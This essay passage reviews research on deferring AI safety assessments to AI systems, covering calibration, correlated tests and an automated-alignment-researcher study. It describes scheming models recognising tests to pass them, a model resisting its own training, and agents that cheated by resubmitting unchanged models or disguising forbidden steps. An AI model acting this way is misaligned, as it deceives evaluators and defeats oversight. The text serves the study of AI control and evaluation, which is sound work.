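Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* suggests that mistakes might shrink instead. A model that is good enough at the start might correct its own faults and build a wiser, better-aligned successor. The essay calls this a "Basin of Good Deference". Its author is fairly confident that something like it exists, but unsure how hard it would be to reach.

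People could keep their formal powers throughout this process. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions, and describes how the first could happen long before the second. For example, a board that votes on every release but depends on one model's assessment of the next model has already handed over trust.

### How an honest process could approve a dangerous model

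Bowkis and colleagues at AISI argue that such a plan could fail catastrophically even if none of the AIs tries to sabotage it. They say the plan has to produce an overall safety assessment that shows a low risk and is *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities are reliable. The paper is about the risk of scheming, but most of the argument applies to other serious harms.

The second premise is that the assessment depends on fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they measure substitutes, such as honesty in a test, and have to judge how much these reveal about the real danger. They also have to combine findings that share assumptions. The poor agreement between experts in *TASTE* supports this premise, as does the models' weak performance.

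If people judge these tasks badly, some mistakes will get through whoever does the work. The third premise is that mistakes in AI-produced research will be harder to find than mistakes in human research, for five reasons:

- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so tell the model under test what the file is for.
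- Agents that share training and data tend to be wrong together, as the overlap between AI reviewers of scientific papers suggests.
- AI can produce far more research than people have time to check.
- Future safety arguments may be too difficult for people to follow.

To illustrate the first reason, suppose AI-written research contains 80 obvious mistakes, of which reviewers catch 90 per cent, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10 per cent. They catch 74 of the 100 and miss 26. If training then removes exactly the mistakes they caught, the next batch contains 8 obvious mistakes and 18 subtle ones, and the same reviewers catch about 9 and miss 17.

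The research has improved, since fewer mistakes get through. But the reviewers now catch only 35 per cent of the mistakes. If they assume they still catch 74 per cent, they will estimate from the 9 mistakes they found that they missed about 3, when they missed 17. To avoid this, a developer has to keep measuring its reviewers' catch rate with new planted flaws, including subtle ones.

The last premise is that nobody can safely learn from a wrong assessment. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but a wrong safety assessment might lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone discovers the mistake. This premise is less convincing for current models, because milder failures often come first. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, for example, exposed behaviour that researchers then learned to reproduce in tests. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current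 models is often easy to catch, but they worry that later models may not show such warning signs.

The argument doesn't establish that people would write better assessments. Human researchers also share biases and blind spots, and the paper doesn't measure how often human or AI assessments are wrong. The argument does show why a long record of human approval would be weak evidence that an AI's assessments are correct.

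### When three tests count as one

An assessment can be badly wrong even if every finding in it is correct. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20 per cent estimate that a model is misaligned, which is odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The model passes three tests. An aligned model would always pass each test, while a misaligned one would pass 1 time in 5, so each pass cuts the odds fivefold. If the tests are independent, the odds become

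0.25 × 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 0.002,

which is a probability of about 0.2 per cent. But if the second and third tests only repeat the first, they add no information. The odds are then 0.25 × 1/5 = 0.05, and the probability is 0.05/1.05, or 4.8 per cent. Two reviewers could agree on every test result and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of 24. If the acceptable risk were 1 per cent, one would support release and the other would oppose it.

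Most sets of tests fall between these extremes. Suppose 10 per cent of misaligned models recognise every test and behave well in all of them. Each of the other 90 per cent has about an 11 per cent chance of passing any given test, regardless of its results on the rest. A misaligned model then still passes any single test about 1 time in 5.

| How the tests are related | Risk after 1 pass | After 3 passes | After 10 passes |
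|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.8% | 0.2% | Less than 0.00001% |
| Some misaligned models recognise them all | 4.8% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| All repeat one test | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

In the middle case, no number of passes can bring the estimate below 2.4 per cent. To lower it further, the developer would need a different kind of evidence, one that a model couldn't influence by recognising a test. Somebody also has to estimate how many misaligned models could pass everything for the same reason, because a list of passes doesn't show that.

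Recognising tests is only one possible common cause. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong. Findings can also become related suddenly, for instance if a new model learns to resist its own training and several earlier results depended on it being unable to.

They doubt that debate or recursive reward modelling can yet solve this problem, though one of them, Irving, helped to invent debate. Both methods break a difficult question into parts that are easier to judge. Debate then combines the answers by deduction, so one false step is enough to defeat an argument. In the example above, each step is true and the mistake lies in how the reviewer combines them.

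A debater could still help by pointing out a shared assumption that the other side had ignored. The judge would then know that 0.2 per cent was too low, but would have to choose a figure between 0.2 and 4.8 per cent. Safety engineers have proposed drawing the connections between findings as a *Bayesian belief network*, a diagram that shows how the probability of one claim depends on others. This lets other people see and dispute the estimate, but doesn't settle how strong the connections are. Asking an AI to select a few key papers would leave less evidence to combine, but the developer would have to trust the selection.

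### What automated researchers have achieved

Some safety research already works well with little human judgement. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the study mentioned earlier, in which Anthropic's agents reduced ten alignment failures. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model. Each agent proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours.

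For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. They cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat.

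The study partly answers the worry that training AI to satisfy its evaluators produces work that only looks good. The best methods also reduced each failure on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In most of these they resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, and in some they disguised a forbidden step. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents, also decided which suspected cases were real, so the count may leave out cheating that it fails to recognise.

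Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to measurable failures because, for these, a benchmark chosen in advance determines whether a fix works, rather than a person's open-ended judgement. They cite Bowkis and colleagues on the danger of automating research without such a check. A new or very rare failure may have no benchmark, which leaves the agents with no score to improve. Failures that appear only over days of work are also slow to measure, so progress on them could fall behind progress in capabilities.

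In one experiment in the study, which resembles a step in a handover, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65 per cent in Petri audits covering the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. This is good evidence that a model can help to align a stronger one. But people had chosen the score that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, and an AI in charge of the overall safety assessment would also have to judge whether that score measured the right things.

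### Conditions for handing over the assessment

Supporters of handover attach conditions to it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith wants people to be able to evaluate AI research adequately, including research that experiments and formal methods can't check. Developers must also either prevent scheming or get safe, expert-level work from AIs despite it. Carlsmith would start with research that experiments or formal methods can check, then use a large amount of it to help automate the rest.

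Redwood Research's essay sets demanding conditions because it imagines AIs working for months with almost no supervision. The AIs should match top human experts on questions where there is little feedback, stay aligned through the equivalent of years of human work, and accept correction and shutdown. The essay favours handing over to models only slightly more capable than the work requires, since more capable ones are more likely to be scheming. Bowkis and colleagues also require the AIs to combine related evidence correctly on the first try.

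The two papers suggest tests for most of these conditions, but each test leaves something important uncertain.

| Condition | How people could test it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The AI isn't scheming | Give it staged opportunities to misbehave | Whether it recognised the test |
| Its judgement matches that of top experts | Give it research problems whose solutions it has never seen | Whether the skill carries over to questions with no known answer |
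| It combines related evidence correctly | Have it forecast linked events whose outcomes are known | Whether safety evidence is linked in similar ways |
| It stays reliable over long projects | Run a trial lasting a fifth as long as the real work | Rare faults, and tasks too dangerous to try |

A more direct test would compare the AI's risk estimates with what happened after release. A developer would need about 300 approved releases without serious harm to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the models the AI approves cause such harm. At 20 major releases a year, that would take 15 years, and the developer would have replaced the AI reviewer many times by then. Human reviewers have no such record either, so this test can't show whether they or the AI are more reliable.

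Checking the AI's work in detail is also slow. Redwood Research expects that, in some areas, experts would need years, or at least many months, to verify a project equivalent to several years of human work. If a developer were in a great hurry and couldn't gain more time, handing over to the AI would probably be the best strategy available, according to the essay, despite "huge risks". That reasoning doesn't apply to a company that can wait, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

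It is easier to show that an AI reviewer isn't ready than to show that it is. A developer could give it three results that come from the same test, without telling it so, and ask for an overall estimate. If it answers 0.2 per cent when the evidence supports only 4.8 per cent, it has failed, and people can see this without settling any fuzzy question. The developer could also give it an old safety case in which people had found a serious gap, and check whether it finds the gap too, as long as the gap had never become public.

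An AI that passed many such tests could reasonably take over part of the work, such as finding the assumptions that a set of results share. Redwood Research expects people to hand over work one task at a time, keeping the tasks on which AIs are not yet reliable. In an overall safety assessment, one of those tasks would be estimating how likely a shared assumption is to be wrong. People may also do this badly, so the developer should publish the human estimate and show how much the final figure would change if that estimate were wrong.
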